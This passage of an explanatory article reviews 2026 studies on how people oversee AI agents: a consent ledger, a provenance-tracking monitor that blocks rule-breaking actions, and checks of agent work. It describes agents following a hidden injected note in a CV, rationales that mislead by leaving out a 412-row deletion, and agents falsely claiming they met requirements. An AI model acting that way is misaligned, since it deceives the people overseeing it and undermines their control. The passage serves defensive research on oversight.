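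That request looks fine because the agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The action breaks the user's rule only because of the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, the problem is visible in the request itself, for example when it names a forbidden recipient.

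The proposed interface, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top. It then shows the exact file and recipient beside the file's history. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The person can open the records behind that statement. The ledger doesn't label the action as a violation, so the person still has to compare it with the restriction.

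Hossain and colleagues ran a test with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The first showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also added the user's restriction and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as that log but connected the relevant ones.

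| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Complete log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower when people saw the ledger than when they saw the short description. About three quarters of that drop came from giving people more facts, since the rate had already fallen to 32.5% with the complete log.

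The benefit of organising those facts is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true effect, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may not reduce unsafe approvals at all, or may reduce them considerably.

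It also didn't help in some of the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and suggest showing the steps that connect the original data to the final file.

The volunteers may have been unusually alert, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Even with the short description, they stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. A developer who sees one dangerous request a month would probably do worse, and might not spend half a minute on each prompt. The study was also exploratory, so its results need to be tested in a larger one.

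### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger can show a consequence only if software has found it first. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's description of it. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links the file to everything that went into it. The record therefore shows that `report.csv` came partly from raw invoice rows, even if the agent calls it a summary. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares this record with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

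In a test without people, the monitor correctly raised an alert for 107 of 120 requests that broke a rule (89.2%), answered "unknown" for six and missed seven. On 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and answered "unknown" twice. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when it couldn't use the links between files. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 30, so a general warning that an action is sensitive can't replace checking the action against what the user has forbidden.

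In a separate test, the monitor blocked every violation or unknown case by itself. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each worked through 120 tasks that contained an attack:

| Model | Unsafe effects without blocking | Unsafe effects with blocking | Harmless tasks completed without blocking | Harmless tasks completed with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
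| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor prevented most of the damage with little disruption to ordinary work, but it depends on complete records. When some events were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7% because it blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate. An agent that works across several outside services would often leave such gaps.

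Asking a person about every flagged violation can let more through than blocking them all. If a monitor flags 89.2% of violations and blocks them, 10.8% get through. If it instead shows each one to a person who approves 24.2% of unsafe requests, about 32% get through (10.8% + 0.892 × 24.2%). The two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block clear violations and that people should decide the unknown cases after being told what evidence is missing. For example, someone who knows where a file came from could settle a case that the monitor can't.

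### Faster checks and false confidence

An explanation can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

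The team then compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a bad one, and a summary may leave out the detail that would reveal it.

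For the final study, the team built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, and links led to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with this interface and with the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
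| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were much more confident in it. With so few participants, even the time saved is uncertain. They were also checking answers to questions rather than approving dangerous actions, so the result may not fully apply to permission prompts.

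The green ticks are a likely cause of the false confidence. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. One participant said a tick made the system look completely certain. A risky step shown with a tick beside "backup exists" could have the same effect if the harness relied only on the agent's claim.

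People can also gain false confidence by checking the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. For example, running a project's tests wouldn't reveal that the agent had opened the test server to the internet.

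### Who writes the rationale

People rarely notice when someone has manipulated an agent, so the agent's rationale can easily mislead them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV made the agent favour that applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts often did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

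Adding a warning did not reliably help. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because a system that warns its users seems open and responsible. The warnings that worked interrupted the person and were easy to check. By that standard, a prompt that links to the file the agent is about to delete is much better than a line of small print saying that agents can make mistakes, which is nearly useless.

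A rationale can be accurate and still persuade more than it informs. For the step in the dashboard plan that drops `sales_targets`, the agent might write:

> This step recreates `sales_targets` with the two extra columns the dashboard needs. I have checked the table's structure. The next step imports this year's targets.

Every statement could be true, but the text leaves out the 412 rows the step would delete. A better rationale mentions the deletion and links to the harness's own row count and backup search, so the person can check both in seconds. It can also state what the harness couldn't determine, since "No record of a backup" is more useful than an unsupported assurance that the data is safe.

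A separate model could write the text, which would at least keep the agent from arguing for its own action. But that model can be wrong too, and a confident mistake may do more harm than a command shown without explanation, because it gives the person a reason to stop checking. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their ledger and call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice.

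If the rationale for every surfaced step is too alarming, people may refuse useful work or learn to ignore the tone. In the ledger study, approvals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%, as the interfaces showed more evidence. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that previews of an action's effects will improve people's decisions and not just increase their confidence, but they leave this to future studies. To test it, researchers would have to count the harmless steps that people refuse as well as the dangerous ones they stop.
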